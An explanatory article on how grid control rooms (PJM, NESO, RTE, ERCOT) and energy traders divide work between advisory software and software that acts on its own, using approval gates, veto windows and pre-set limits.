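# Decision support and decision execution: AI tools in grid operation and energy trading

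## What separates a tool that advises from one that acts?

Electricity companies use software, and increasingly artificial intelligence, to run power grids and trade power. Some of these tools provide decision support, giving information or recommendations to a person who then decides and acts. Others provide decision execution, where the tool's output takes effect as a switching command on the grid or an order on an exchange without a separate human decision. Both kinds can use the same forecast and calculation, so a description of the software often doesn't show which kind it is.

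A forecast in a grid control room shows that rising wind will overload a high-voltage line in 20 minutes. A tool searches the possible remedies and finds that changing the connections at a nearby substation would send some of the power by another route. If the tool only advises, it shows this remedy to the operator, who tries it in a simulator, perhaps phones a neighbouring control room, and then sends the switching command or does something else. If the tool acts, it sends the command itself, and the operator learns of it from a changed symbol on the display. The data, forecast and remedy are the same in both cases. But if the forecast is wrong, the operator with the advising tool has most of the 20 minutes to notice before any breakers move, whereas the acting tool has already moved them.

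A standard way to locate the difference, from human factors research, is to divide what a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*). Collecting meter readings and weather data is acquisition, and predicting the overload is analysis. The tool does both whether it only displays a remedy or also carries it out. When it only displays a remedy, it does part of the choosing, because it proposes one, but none of the carrying out. The model's purpose was to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far, on the view that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing them.

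The four stages refined an older ten-level scale that came from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people steer undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. The scale runs from a human who does everything to a computer that acts without asking. Today's autonomy levels trace back to it, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which grades the risks of AI agents (systems built on a language model that plan steps and use software tools to carry them out). Sheridan was surprised at how seriously people took the level descriptions. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, in a 2020 paper on the site of the STS Roundtable, objected to the scale's single dimension because it covers only cases where more automation means less human control. Control rooms provide counterexamples, since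 software there can do all of the analysis while people operate every switch.

### What a control room does

A power grid holds almost no energy in its wires, so generation has to match consumption from second to second. When consumption exceeds generation, the missing energy comes from the spinning generators, which slow down, and the frequency of the whole grid drops below its nominal 50 hertz (60 in North America). If it drops too far, protective equipment starts disconnecting customers and power plants. The system operator, the organisation that keeps a grid balanced and within its limits, therefore keeps reserves that can respond within seconds or minutes, along with some cruder measures. *Designing and implementing innovative market mechanisms for the power system*, from the French system operator RTE, describes one of these measures. When the grid faces a serious and immediate threat,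 RTE can interrupt an industrial customer's consumption within a few seconds, in exchange for payment.

Besides balancing supply and demand, a grid has to keep the power flowing through each line within that line's limit. A line that carries too much current heats up and sags, and protective relays will disconnect it. Its load then moves to other lines, which may overload and disconnect in turn, and this can turn a local fault into a regional blackout.

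In North American control rooms, people take most of the actions that keep the grid reliable. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) describes how thousands of measurements arrive every few seconds while a small amount of automation, such as the feedback system that adjusts generator output, runs in the background. Operators send commands to remote equipment through a supervisory control system, or ask a field crew to drive out and turn the crank. They coordinate by phone in a fixed pattern in which the listener repeats each instruction back.

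Their main tool is contingency analysis, or the N-1 test, which calculates whether the grid would stay within its limits if any one component failed. The software takes a model of the grid's current state, removes one line, transformer or generator, and recalculates the flows, then repeats this for each component in turn. For the western interconnection of North America, a single run can cover more than 9,000 cases. Reliability standards require an assessment every 30 minutes, and most utilities do one every five minutes.

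An example from Anderson and colleagues shows what the test adds. Three lines connect two substations, and one is out of service. The other two each carry 70% of their limit, so neither is overloaded. If one of them failed, an experienced operator would estimate that the other had to carry 140% of its limit. The full calculation, which accounts for power flowing along other routes, gives an overload of 34.8%, slightly below the estimated 40%. Either way, one more fault would overload a line, so the operator has to act before it happens.

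The remedies differ in cost. Switching a line or a capacitor costs the utility nothing directly. Changing the dispatch (instructing power plants and batteries to produce or consume different amounts) costs money because it moves the system away from the cheapest plan. Operators cut off customers only in emergencies. An operator usually tests a proposed remedy against the present state of the grid, then against the other contingencies, and then submits it to a regional reliability coordinator for approval. So control rooms already had a review gate, a point where a proposed action stops until someone approves it, and people made the proposals.

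European practice looks similar. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes how RTE's operators had forecasts in five-minute steps for the next few hours, searched for remedies mostly by hand, and checked them in a simulator. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) reports that staff at both system operators in the study still choose switching actions from experience and expert judgement.

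### Where power prices come from

The same physical limits affect traders through three prices. One is set in the day-ahead market, an auction in which buyers and sellers submit bids and offers for each period of the next day. Offers are ranked from the lowest price up and bids from the highest down, and the point where they cross sets one price for everyone in a zone. European auctions account for limited capacity between zones but not for bottlenecks inside them. A good part of the control room's work is clearing those bottlenecks afterwards, by switching or by paying some plants to produce more and others less.

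Intraday trading then continues until shortly before delivery. Much of it works like a stock exchange, in that each trade has its own price. Prices move as forecasts change and power plants break down. After delivery, the system operator compares what each company traded with what its meters recorded and charges or credits the difference at the imbalance price. That price reflects the cost of rebalancing the grid, and nobody knows it for certain in advance.

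Suppose a wind farm has sold 100 megawatt-hours for one hour of the evening, and a new forecast puts its output at only 80. Its trader can buy the missing 20 on the intraday market at, say, €85 each, for €1,700, or wait and pay the imbalance price. Waiting costs €800 if that price comes out at €40, but €8,000 if the grid is short of power and the price reaches €400. Doing nothing is therefore also a trading position, and a tool takes that position whenever it stops to wait for an answer.

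### Five arrangements

Some tools only display a forecast, others act alone, and several designs fall in between. Five arrangements cover the cases that matter on the grid and in the market. The table applies each to the overloading line and to the wind farm that is 20 megawatt-hours short. The time windows and limits are illustrative.

| Arrangement | On the grid | In the market | If nobody responds |
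|---|---|---|---|
| The tool informs | It shows the coming overload | It shows the shortfall and current prices | Nothing changes |
| The tool recommends | It also names a switching action; the operator enters the command | It also suggests buying 20 MWh at up to €90; the trader enters the order | Nothing changes |
| The tool acts after approval | It prepares the command and sends it once the operator confirms | It prepares the order and submits it once the trader confirms | The command or order waits, and the problem remains |
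| The tool acts unless vetoed | It announces the command and sends it after five minutes unless the operator cancels | It announces the order and submits it after one minute unless the trader cancels | The action goes ahead |
| The tool acts alone within pre-set limits | It switches whenever it predicts an overload, using only actions on a fixed list | It buys whenever the forecast falls, up to 30 MWh and €120 per MWh | The action goes ahead, up to the limits |

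A tool that informs leaves the choice to the person, while one that recommends narrows it, often to a single option. Recommendations can therefore introduce automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking other evidence.

A person decides both when a tool only recommends and when it acts after approval, but the operator's work differs. An operator who has to enter a switching command must at least work out which breakers it involves, while one who only presses a confirm button does not have to. However, retyping commands takes time and introduces errors. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes a prototype that uses the approval design on a simulated grid. The software proposes several switching actions, with an N-1 check among the safety considerations. The operator evaluates them and selects one, the change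 takes effect, and the display shows the new state of the grid. The suggestions arrive in under a second, so the operator's thinking time accounts for nearly all of the delay in such a system.

Approval and veto are easy to confuse because both let a person say no, but they lead to different results when that person is on the phone about another fault. If the tool needs approval, the remedy waits in a queue and the line overloads at 2.20. If the tool can act unless someone vetoes it, the switching goes ahead, whether or not it was a good idea. The same difference applies when the trader is absent. If the trade needs approval, the company goes into delivery 20 megawatt-hours short and pays whatever the imbalance price turns out to be. If the trade goes ahead unless vetoed, the company owns 20 megawatt-hours that it may not have wanted at the price paid. An operator can often switch a line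 back, but a trader normally cannot undo a completed trade and can only make an opposite one, perhaps at a loss.

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), on AI in critical infrastructure, also treats the line between supervision and required approval as crucial. Under supervision, a person can override the tool by rejecting or changing what it is doing, whereas required approval makes the person's consent part of the decision. Decision execution begins at the same line. A tool that must wait for approval counts as decision support even if it then carries out the action, because its output has no effect without a separate human decision. A tool that acts unless vetoed needs no such decision, so it counts as decision execution. A veto window is not a review gate, because the action does not stop there.

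When a tool acts alone, the human decision comes earlier, when someone chooses limits such as the 30 megawatt-hours and the €120. These pre-set limits are fixed numerical bounds that block any action outside them, whether a person or a tool proposed it, so they can also be used when a human makes or approves the trades. European law covers some of these uses under its own category, algorithmic trading, whose boundaries do not match the five arrangements.

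A single product can also fall under more than one arrangement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents by the role left to the user. At its second-highest level the user is an "approver", whom the agent asks only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or is about to do something consequential. In the terms used here, such an agent acts alone on routine steps and after approval on the others. At the highest level the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch, but cannot veto each action. It is therefore safer to classify each kind of action separately than to put one label on the whole tool.

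### Two distinctions that cut across this one

On the grid, the software that acts alone is usually conventional and the AI tools mostly advise, though people often assume the reverse. *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)* (Parisot, 2025) presents a controller that RTE uses to manage areas of around ten substations. It relies on model predictive control, a conventional engineering method that needs an explicit model of the network but not machine learning. The controller measures the state of the local grid, calculates how the network would respond over the coming period in 15-second steps, and works out the best sequence of actions. It carries out only the first set of actions before measuring again. In an illustration in RTE's *R&D Strategic Roadmap* (2025), a battery is charging at 12 megawatts within 5 seconds, a circuit breaker opens within 5 seconds, and a cap of 36 megawatts takes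 effect at one site within 45 seconds.

No operator approves these steps one by one. The controller follows set-points from the control centre, a division of labour that dates from the early plans. In *Model predictive control framework for congestion management with large batteries*, the local controller sends orders every five seconds but has no forecast and takes no preventive action, while a scheduler above it handles the N-1 analysis. The roadmap that describes the automatic controllers also calls for new decision-support tools for RTE's operators, so one organisation is developing both kinds of tool at once.

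Contingency analysis is also conventional, and it only provides information. Researchers have proposed AI versions since the 1970s, but Anderson and colleagues found that few, if any, had reached utility control rooms, because the grid's layout keeps changing, which makes valid training data hard to assemble.

The same AI agent can either run a grid itself or advise the people who do. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) starts from an agent that had won a competition by running a simulated grid of 118 substations and 186 lines unaided, with a chance to act every five minutes. The agent kept the grid going in 82% of cases, compared with 75% for a method that could only change power plants' output, and it cut the cost of such changes by 60%. The paper then describes using the same agent to propose day-ahead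 plans and to suggest remedies to operators in real time.

How accurate a tool is and whether it advises or acts are separate questions. Fuxjäger and colleagues tested how the agent's switching plans held up when the wind forecast was wrong, for instance when wind output was 10% higher or lower than expected throughout the grid. More than 75% of the actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing, but a small share caused overloads that could have been disastrous on a real grid. These results would be the same whether the plans went to a screen or straight to the breakers. Where the plans go determines whether a person or a fixed check has a chance to stop the bad ones.

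Even with a very accurate tool, someone has to choose how strongly to prefer switching over changes to power plants' output. The agent has a setting for this. In the middle position, its plans needed about a fifth of the output changes of a plan without switching and a little over half the switching operations of a plan that used only switching. They left less than 1% of the original congestion. A system operator with ageing breakers might prefer fewer switching operations, even if that means more output changes. With an advisory tool, the operator can compare the alternatives side by side and choose for each plan, but if the tool acts alone, somebody has to make the choice in advance.

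## What runs automatically on the power grid, and what waits for an operator?

Whether a person decides an action on the grid depends mostly on how much time there is. A short circuit can destroy equipment in well under a second, so the response has to be automatic. If a utility asks to take a line out for maintenance next week, several people have time to study the request. The table lists actions from fastest to slowest. Its two exact intervals are for PJM, the system operator for all or part of 13 US states and the capital. They come from *EMS* (Shah, 2024), a briefing by a PJM engineer. The other times show only the rough scale.

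| Action | Time scale | Who or what decides | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relays disconnect a faulty line | Milliseconds | The relay | Choose its settings in advance |
| Frequency response: batteries and power plants adjust their output | Seconds | A controller at each site | Buy the capacity in advance |
| Automatic generation control corrects the remaining imbalance | Every 2 seconds | Central software | Supervise it |
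| Economic dispatch sets power plants' output | Every 5 minutes | A dispatcher, from software proposals | Choose and approve a version |
| Switching and redispatch relieve overloads | Minutes to hours | An operator | Find a remedy and test it in a simulator |
| Outage planning schedules maintenance | Days or longer | Planning engineers | Study each request, then accept or move it |

### Actions too fast for approval

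Decision execution on the grid is much older than AI. Relays have disconnected faulty lines for more than a century. A relay measures the current and voltage on a line and opens the breakers when the readings match those of a fault. Engineers decide beforehand which readings count as a fault, and nobody reviews a disconnection until after it happens.

Some automatic schemes also let the grid carry more power. A person decides whether to arm an intertrip, which then automatically disconnects a chosen generator as soon as a particular fault occurs. Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) normally arms one where a fault could make a generator unstable, according to NESO's *Skip rates*. Without the intertrip, engineers would normally have to restrict that generator in advance.

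Frequency response is also automatic. When a large power plant fails and the frequency drops, batteries and other plants detect the change at their own sites and adjust their output without waiting for an instruction. On an average day NESO can have up to 4 gigawatts of this fast response, according to its *Dispatch Transparency Forum Q&A Document*. People decide how much to buy and from whom.

Automatic generation control then corrects what is left. At PJM, this software runs every two seconds. It calculates the area control error, which is roughly the difference between PJM's actual and planned power exchange with its neighbours, adjusted for frequency. It then sends new signals to the plants that PJM pays to follow them, which takes about two seconds.

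People act soon after these first responses. Shah explains that when a power plant trips, the plants that follow the automatic signal react first. A PJM dispatcher then declares an event and messages everyone holding reserves, and staff at those plants bring the reserves online by hand. The dispatcher can't wait for the five-minute dispatch software, which may take 10 to 15 minutes to reflect the loss of the plant.

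### One click every five minutes at PJM

PJM's dispatch software takes in the state of the grid, the power plants' offers and a forecast of demand. It looks for the cheapest set of output levels that meets demand, keeps enough reserves and holds the flow on each line within its limit. A run starts automatically every five minutes and takes about a minute and a half to solve. The results appear on the display 20 to 30 seconds later. The dispatcher reviews them for two to two and a half minutes, which is longer than the calculation takes, and then approves a version in about three seconds. The new output levels reach the plants about ten seconds after that. On average, about five minutes pass between the estimate of the grid's state and the approval.

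Each run produces several versions, called cases (three in 2019, five by 2024). In the older design, the cases differed in load bias, the number of megawatts operators had added to or subtracted from the demand forecast. The dispatcher approved one by selecting a plus, zero or minus button, according to a PJM training presentation (2020). The dispatcher chose the case that would keep the area control error within limits while respecting the line constraints.

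The checks relied partly on experience. According to PJM (2019), dispatchers looked for unusually high or low values and for data alarms, and checked whether the right plants were moving in the right direction. A strange price could also be a sign of bad input data. FERC (2020), the US federal energy regulator, noted in an order on PJM's dispatch that the runs started automatically but approval was manual.

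PJM's software acts only after staff approve its solution, so it is decision support. Tariff text from PJM (2022) requires an approved solution for every five-minute target. If the software fails or staff cannot approve a solution for another operational reason, one fallback is to keep the last approved solution in force. After approval, the generation control software runs a fixed check that compares the output levels with each plant's economic limits before the levels go out.

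*Five Minute Dispatch and Pricing* (Josyula, 2019), a presentation by PJM's independent market monitor, gives the best published approval figures. Between January and May 2019 the software solved 242,076 cases, and dispatchers approved 62,252 of them, or 26%. Every run produced three alternatives, and a dispatcher would normally want at most one, so leaving the other 74% unapproved did not mean rejecting them as wrong. If dispatchers never approved two cases from the same run, they took one from about 77% of the runs. Runs also came every three minutes at the time, while the targets they were for were five minutes apart, so some runs were surplus. On average, dispatchers approved a case about every three and a half minutes, day and night. PJM changed its dispatch timing in November 2021, so today's figures will be different.

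The same data contain a better sign that dispatchers were using their judgement. In 2,341 of the solved cases, the plan fell short of the required reserves. Dispatchers approved 28 of these, or 1.2%, compared with 26% of all cases. They may have recognised that the shortage came from an unrealistic demand figure and chosen another version from the same run, and they may also have been reluctant to approve a plan that would raise prices. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right, but dispatchers clearly didn't treat the versions as interchangeable.

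Operators also influenced the proposals before the software calculated them. Their adjustment, called load bias, was negative in 73% of the cases run in those five months, by an average of 843 megawatts, and zero in only 12%. Operators make it in response to actual demand, exchanges with neighbours and power plant performance, so it corrects for more than a poor forecast. Because they make it before the software runs, comparing the software's output with the approved plan would understate how much people contributed.

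Sometimes approval isn't enough and a dispatcher has to act outside the software. *Education* (Shah, 2024), a second briefing, gives the example of a solar plant whose owner has told PJM it can produce 100 megawatts, although it is producing only 50. A line is overloaded, and more output from this plant would relieve it. The software instructs the plant to produce 100 megawatts and, in its next calculation, treats the overload as solved. But there isn't enough sun for the plant to produce more than 50, so the line stays overloaded. The dispatcher sees this on a separate system and has to instruct another plant manually.

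The optimisation works as designed here, and the problem comes from a wrong number submitted by the plant's owner. A related problem arises when an owner submits no figure for how quickly a plant can change its output. The software then uses a default of 9,999, which is effectively no limit, so the plant's instructions can swing sharply from one interval to the next. According to Shah, the growing number of wind and solar plants with high or missing values had already made these problems worse.

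### One command for hundreds of batteries in Britain

Britain's control room moved towards automation because of the number of instructions it had to send. Power plants and batteries submit prices for raising or lowering their output in the Balancing Mechanism, the market that NESO uses to keep the grid balanced close to real time. An engineer traditionally needed about 40 seconds to instruct one unit, according to Utility Week's *Opening up balancing to batteries*. At that speed, instructing 100 small batteries would take more than an hour, while one large gas plant could provide the same power with a single instruction. Engineers therefore had a practical reason to pass over batteries, even if they were cheaper.

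NESO introduced the Open Balancing Platform in December 2023. Its core is an optimiser written by Waqquas Bukhsh, a lecturer at the University of Strathclyde. An engineer enters a requirement, such as 100 megawatts in 15 minutes. The software sorts the available units by price, accounts for technical limits such as how quickly they can change output, and returns a list of instructions. The engineer can send the whole list, which can contain hundreds of instructions, with a single command, or remove some units and run the calculation again.

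NESO reports that the daily number of instructions to batteries rose by 1,347% between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2025, while the energy involved rose by 425%. The average instruction therefore shrank to a little over a third of its earlier size. This fits battery fund manager Ben Guest's complaint in Utility Week that batteries were getting many more trades, but tiny ones.

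Bukhsh told the magazine that the software had "taken out that human element." He said the computer now made the decision based on costs, and engineers only needed to check that everything looked all right before pressing the button. The system is still decision support, like PJM's software. But a PJM dispatcher has a few minutes to study the plan covered by each approval, while a British engineer may be approving hundreds of separate purchases at once.

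The approval step did not prevent an early mistake. Soon after the launch, the optimiser bought small volumes of energy from batteries at extremely high prices, including some at £10,000 per megawatt-hour. Paul Mason of the battery developer Harmony Energy thought the owners had probably set these prices because they did not want to deliver. The system operator traced the problem to rare cases in which the software changed a unit's output quickly around the boundary between two settlement periods, the half-hours used for settling accounts. It stopped using the platform for batteries until it had a fix on 8 January 2024. A pre-set price limit would have blocked these purchases without relying on an engineer to notice the price in a long list.

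NESO publishes a figure on skipped units, which are cheaper units that were available when the control room paid more for another. If an engineer instructs a gas plant at £110 per megawatt-hour when a suitable battery had offered £90, the battery has been skipped. The engineer may have removed the battery from the optimiser's list, but the optimiser may also have left it out, or the gas plant may have been on a different list. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often staff reject the software's advice.

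Dyke, NESO's director of system operations, reports in *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps* that the overall skip rate fell from 43% in January 2025 to 32% in December. Kirk Wilson, Echbima and colleagues (2026) report in *Dispatch Efficiency Beyond Energy* that it then stayed between 29% and 31% from January to May 2026, compared with 38% to 43% a year earlier. They credit better control room tools, including some that show engineers when skips occur. This is NESO's own explanation of a before-and-after comparison, and several things changed over the same period.

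The skip rate for batteries alone fell from 49% in the first half of 2025 to 38% in the first half of 2026, according to ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026). Modo Energy was more pessimistic about summer 2026, when batteries offered more than twice as much volume as in summer 2025 but NESO accepted almost exactly the same amount. The two findings are compatible because the skip rate counts only offers that were cheap enough and technically usable, while Modo Energy compares what NESO accepted with everything batteries offered.

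A NESO study of root causes found that the way the control room divides its work strongly affects skips. The control room groups units into zones, such as batteries, wind or the north of the country, partly to spread the workload and partly to suit the dispatch software. If staff accept an expensive unit in one zone, they can pass over a cheaper one in another without deciding to. The study also tested something close to another possible explanation, that engineers fall back on familiar power plants when the grid is unsteady, and found no measurable relationship between skipped volume and swings in frequency.

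Engineers sometimes skip a battery on purpose, and they can have a good reason. On a windy day, the lines out of Scotland may be full. If a battery north of the bottleneck is due to discharge, which would worsen the congestion, NESO pays to stop it. The battery stays charged and is due to discharge again later, so NESO has to pay again. Each payment can be the cheapest action in its half-hour while the total keeps growing. Kirk Wilson and colleagues put the extra cost at between £58.2 million and £97.9 million in 2025. By comparison, the skips NESO counts in ordinary energy balancing cost about £2.9 million a month, or £35 million a year.

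An engineer who has watched this happen twice may leave the battery alone the third time and pay a wind farm to reduce its output instead. This counts as a skip in the statistics, although it may have saved money. But an engineer on another shift may decide differently, and Kirk Wilson and colleagues list this inconsistency as a problem for the companies involved. One option on NESO's shortlist is a fixed rule that all engineers should reduce generation before storage behind such a bottleneck, as some already choose to do. NESO consulted on its options in October and November 2026.

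This kind of change is attractive because the control room takes so many balancing actions. It took more than 200,000 in June 2026, or between four and five a minute. Under a plan described in Modo Energy's *NESO Roadmap 2026*, engineers would set the limits for a congested part of the grid, and the optimiser would work out the cheapest dispatch over time within those limits. NESO scheduled the start for April 2026 and aimed to reduce manual intervention. The platform is also taking on more types of plant. NESO (2025) lists instructions to wind farms among its recent additions, and NESO expects the platform to replace the older systems by 2027.

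### Where the newer AI comes in

The optimisers at PJM and NESO are conventional software. They search for the cheapest solution under rules that engineers wrote, and they don't learn from data. Machine learning is used mainly at an earlier stage, in forecasting. PJM's dispatch software uses a neural network's forecast of demand, which covers the next six hours and updates every five minutes. So a learned model already affects the output levels that PJM sends to power plants, but only after a conventional calculation and a dispatcher's approval.

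ERCOT, which manages about 90% of the electricity demand in Texas, also started with forecasting. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two tools in use by August of that year. One predicts how much energy is stored in the state's batteries, and the other predicts the consumption of large flexible users. The forecasts run from two hours ahead, in five-minute steps, to a week ahead. The main prediction averages the results of several models, and a separate deep learning model adds a forecast for some extreme weather. In the four-stage model, these tools perform analysis, and others choose what action to take.

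A third tool, still in development when ERCOT published the paper, looks for errors in market prices. ERCOT had found that most strange prices came from wrong input data in its dispatch software. Its existing check relied on fixed rules, took a lot of staff time and could miss a problem for more than six months. The new tool examines both the inputs and the prices to find the cause. It could help with errors like the one in PJM's solar example, where a sound calculation starts from a wrong number.

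ERCOT lists real-time advice from large language models only as a potential use. A model could review incoming grid measurements, point out problems and suggest adjustments. In an emergency, it might recommend disconnecting some customers. The paper describes these suggestions as going to operators, and it calls language models promising as supportive tools if experts oversee them. Elsewhere, it says that "AI-driven automation" could reduce manual errors and improve real-time control. That could include executing decisions, but ERCOT doesn't describe any AI system that would send commands by itself.

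Several projects already give operators or planners this kind of help, also without issuing commands. TenneT, the Dutch system operator, developed GridOptions to search a day ahead for changes in substation connections that would relieve expected overloads. Planners choose from the alternatives it shows them. California's system operator has tried a generative AI tool called Genie, from the software company OATI, on the outage reports that its engineers otherwise search by hand. Genie produces text for engineers to read, so a mistake can mislead them without directly disconnecting a line.

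GridMind, from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, lets an engineer request a grid study in ordinary language. The language model chooses the calculation and runs it in a conventional solver. The power flows in the answer therefore come from a physical model of the grid, although the language model can still misread the question or describe the result badly. eGridGPT, a project at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL, since renamed NLR), similarly uses simulation to check what the language model suggests, and it leaves the decision to the operator. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) lists "deference to expertise" and close attention to current operations among the principles for such work.

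System operators expect to make more use of AI, though not all of them specify how much more. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concludes that AI has enormous potential that will take time to realise. In its innovation summary for 2024–25, NESO says its Volta programme aims to "revolutionise the operation of our control room", and describes related work on optimisation tools and adaptive models.

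Better AI models would remove only some of the obstacles. The weaknesses ERCOT sees in language models include limited training on power systems and a poor fit with physical principles. Newer models or a connection to a solver can help with both. But ERCOT's data are scattered across separate systems and often incomplete, and few of its staff have experience with machine learning. The security standards for the North American grid also limit its use of cloud computing, where companies in other industries run their heaviest calculations. ERCOT suggests that the definitions in those standards may need to change first.

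## How do energy traders divide advice from execution?

Like control rooms, energy traders approve some actions themselves and leave others to software, and the split depends mainly on how fast the market moves. For the day-ahead auction, a company prepares one set of bids a day and has hours to check it. In continuous intraday trading, software can change an order within milliseconds. EPEX SPOT, one of Europe's largest power exchanges, traded 676 terawatt-hours in its day-ahead markets in 2025 and 241 in its intraday markets, according to its parent company, EEX Group (2026). Intraday volume grew faster, by 13% in a year compared with 3% for day-ahead.

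### One megawatt-hour from forecast to delivery

Suppose a wind farm will produce power between six and seven tomorrow evening. This morning, a weather model predicts the wind speed, and the company's software converts it into a production forecast of 100 megawatt-hours. A trader can then compare several weather services, or correct the forecast if it doesn't account for a broken turbine. An uncorrected mistake affects every later step. Nord Pool's *REMIT Best Practice* (2026), a guide that the Nordic power exchange wrote with about 20 energy and trading companies, lists late or wrong forecasts among the causes of erroneous orders.

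Next, software calculates the company's position, which is the difference between what it expects to produce and what it has already sold. The company has sold nothing for that hour yet, so it has 100 megawatt-hours to sell. The software drafts a bid for the day-ahead auction, and the trader checks the price and volume before bidding closes at noon. The exchange's computer then matches all the bids at once, and the company sells its full 100 megawatt-hours.

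Overnight, a new forecast predicts only 99 megawatt-hours, so the company has sold one more than it expects to produce. An algorithm connected to the intraday market may offer €85 for a replacement, raise the offer to €86 and complete the purchase before a trader has seen the new forecast. The trader could have set a lower price limit beforehand or told the software to wait for the next forecast, but can't withdraw the offer once another company's order matches it.

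At six in the evening, the turbines produce whatever the wind allows. Software can still compare production with the plan and alert the traders to a large gap, so they don't sell more power that they can't deliver. Once trading closes, the company pays the imbalance price for any remaining shortfall.

### When a signal becomes an order

The Dutch regulator ACM interviewed traders and exchanges and surveyed trading companies for ACM's *Algorithmic Trading in Wholesale Energy Markets* (2024). The study describes three types of algorithm:

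- A signal generator predicts prices or points out a trading opportunity.
- An execution algorithm carries out a trade that someone else has decided on, choosing when and in what portions to place the orders.
- A trading algorithm also decides whether to trade at all.

A company can build a trading algorithm by connecting a signal generator that previously advised a trader directly to an execution algorithm. The forecast and the calculation don't have to change.

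Execution algorithms are harder to classify. A trader who tells one to buy 20 megawatt-hours for at most €90 each has made the main decision, but doesn't approve the individual orders. The algorithm might buy two megawatt-hours at a time over half an hour to avoid pushing up the price. It acts alone within pre-set limits, but those limits cover only that one 20-megawatt-hour purchase.

Twelve companies in ACM's survey used or were developing algorithms for power trading. About nine reported signal algorithms, which are advisory, and about nine reported trading algorithms. They applied machine learning mainly to signals, but also to some trading algorithms. The survey was small, only about a fifth of the companies contacted replied, and ACM did not check their answers against their systems.

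### Hours to check an auction bid

A review gate suits the day-ahead auction because no trade happens until bidding closes. A trader can submit a bid in the morning, find a mistake an hour later and replace it at no cost. Nord Pool recommends that a second, independent person check the final bids. It also recommends submitting approximate "safety bids" well before the deadline and updating them later, so that the company still has a bid in the auction if its computers fail just before bidding closes.

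Traders who type bids by hand sometimes swap the price and the volume, confuse purchases with sales, or copy figures from the wrong day. Nord Pool therefore suggests limiting manual steps, but warns that automation can introduce its own errors. With automatic data transfer, a trader reviews a bid that software has prepared, much as a PJM dispatcher reviews a dispatch plan.

The harm a mistaken offer does depends on its price as well as its volume, so checking only the volume doesn't show how serious the mistake is. In one of Nord Pool's examples, a company accidentally offers 500 megawatts too much at €30 per megawatt-hour, and the auction price is €40. The company sells the extra 500 megawatts, which it didn't mean to sell at that price, and may have lowered the price for everyone, as happened on a much larger scale in Finland in 2023. In another example, the company offers the same extra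 volume at €250 and the auction price is €50, so nobody buys it.

The company in the first example can try to buy the power back on the intraday market. But its mistake may count as inside information, because other traders would change their prices if they knew about it. If so, the company has to publish the mistake before trading on it. A check before noon would have avoided both the buyback and any need to publish.

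### Orders too fast to read

In continuous trading, a trade happens as soon as a buy order and a sell order match, so there is no common deadline before which everyone can check their orders. The Dutch intraday market has 168 products for each delivery day: 24 hourly, 48 half-hourly and 96 quarter-hourly. A new wind forecast can change what a company needs to buy or sell in dozens of them at once. Some companies that ACM interviewed said manual trading was becoming difficult or even impossible in certain energy markets. Andreas Hoff of Trayport, which sells trading software, told the futures industry association FIA that it was "really hard to compete in spot power if you don't have an algo."

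Automated systems handled 44% of the volume traded on EPEX in 2020 and 70% in 2024, according to figures cited in *REMIT Quarterly* (2026), published by ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators. These figures don't show how often software chose the trade, since an algorithm that executes a trader's decision is also an automated system. EPEX told S&P Global (2023) that 56% of the volume in its continuous markets in 2022 came through direct software connections, but this is an even looser measure because companies use those connections both for automated trading and for passing orders on.

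The number of orders per trade in Europe's continuous intraday power markets also rose roughly linearly between 2016 and 2025. ACER counts every submission, amendment and cancellation as an order, so an algorithm that places an order, changes its price eight times and then trades has used nine orders for one trade.

ACM describes a pattern, called an improvement loop, in which two algorithms can place many orders without trading. Suppose algorithms A and B are both selling, and each is designed to offer the lowest price. The next cheapest seller asks €90. A and B undercut each other by 10 cents at a time until A reaches €81.90, which is below the lowest price B may accept. B then raises its price to €89.90, just below the third seller. A now needs only €89.80 to remain the cheapest, so it raises its price too. B can then undercut A again, and the loop restarts.

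A person approving each of these price changes would slow the algorithm down and learn very little, because every price is within its limit and each step is only a few cents, except when an algorithm jumps back up. The problem comes from how the two programs respond to each other. At thousands of changes a minute, other traders may no longer be able to read the list of available orders. Some companies therefore limit how far an algorithm can move its price, or compare each new price with the last trade.

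Software has a more advisory role in slower markets. None of the companies in ACM's survey used algorithms for over-the-counter deals, which traders arrange directly with each other or through brokers. In forward markets, where companies trade power for delivery much further ahead, trades are larger and important news is less frequent. Algorithms there mainly help with analysis and execution, according to *Algorithmic power trading explained* by the market data company Montel. Trading volume also matters. Algorithms dominate trading in Dutch gas for delivery the following month because so many companies buy and sell it.

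### The trader as supervisor

Tim Kummerfeld, head of intraday power trading at Danske Commodities, told S&P Global that traders had become "more like pilots steering the plane." They form a view of the market and then direct the algorithms that trade on it. The company had gone from manual intraday trading to almost full automation in about five years.

For example, a trader may think that the evening wind forecast is too high. If the trader is right, power will be scarcer than the market expects and the price will probably rise. The trader tells an algorithm to start buying early, raises its position limit from 10 to 30 megawatt-hours and sets a maximum price of €120 per megawatt-hour. The algorithm may place hundreds of orders under these settings. If the trader is wrong, the company could spend up to €3,600 on power it doesn't need, though it can resell the power at the market price.

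Companies differ in when they require traders to review algorithmic trading. At one company in ACM's study, a signal generator sends the trader a request to trade a certain volume with a certain strategy. The trader and the person responsible for the signal generator both check the settings before trading starts. Another company requires review only in unusual cases. Its algorithm runs until it reaches a predefined limit, and the trader then has to click to let it continue.

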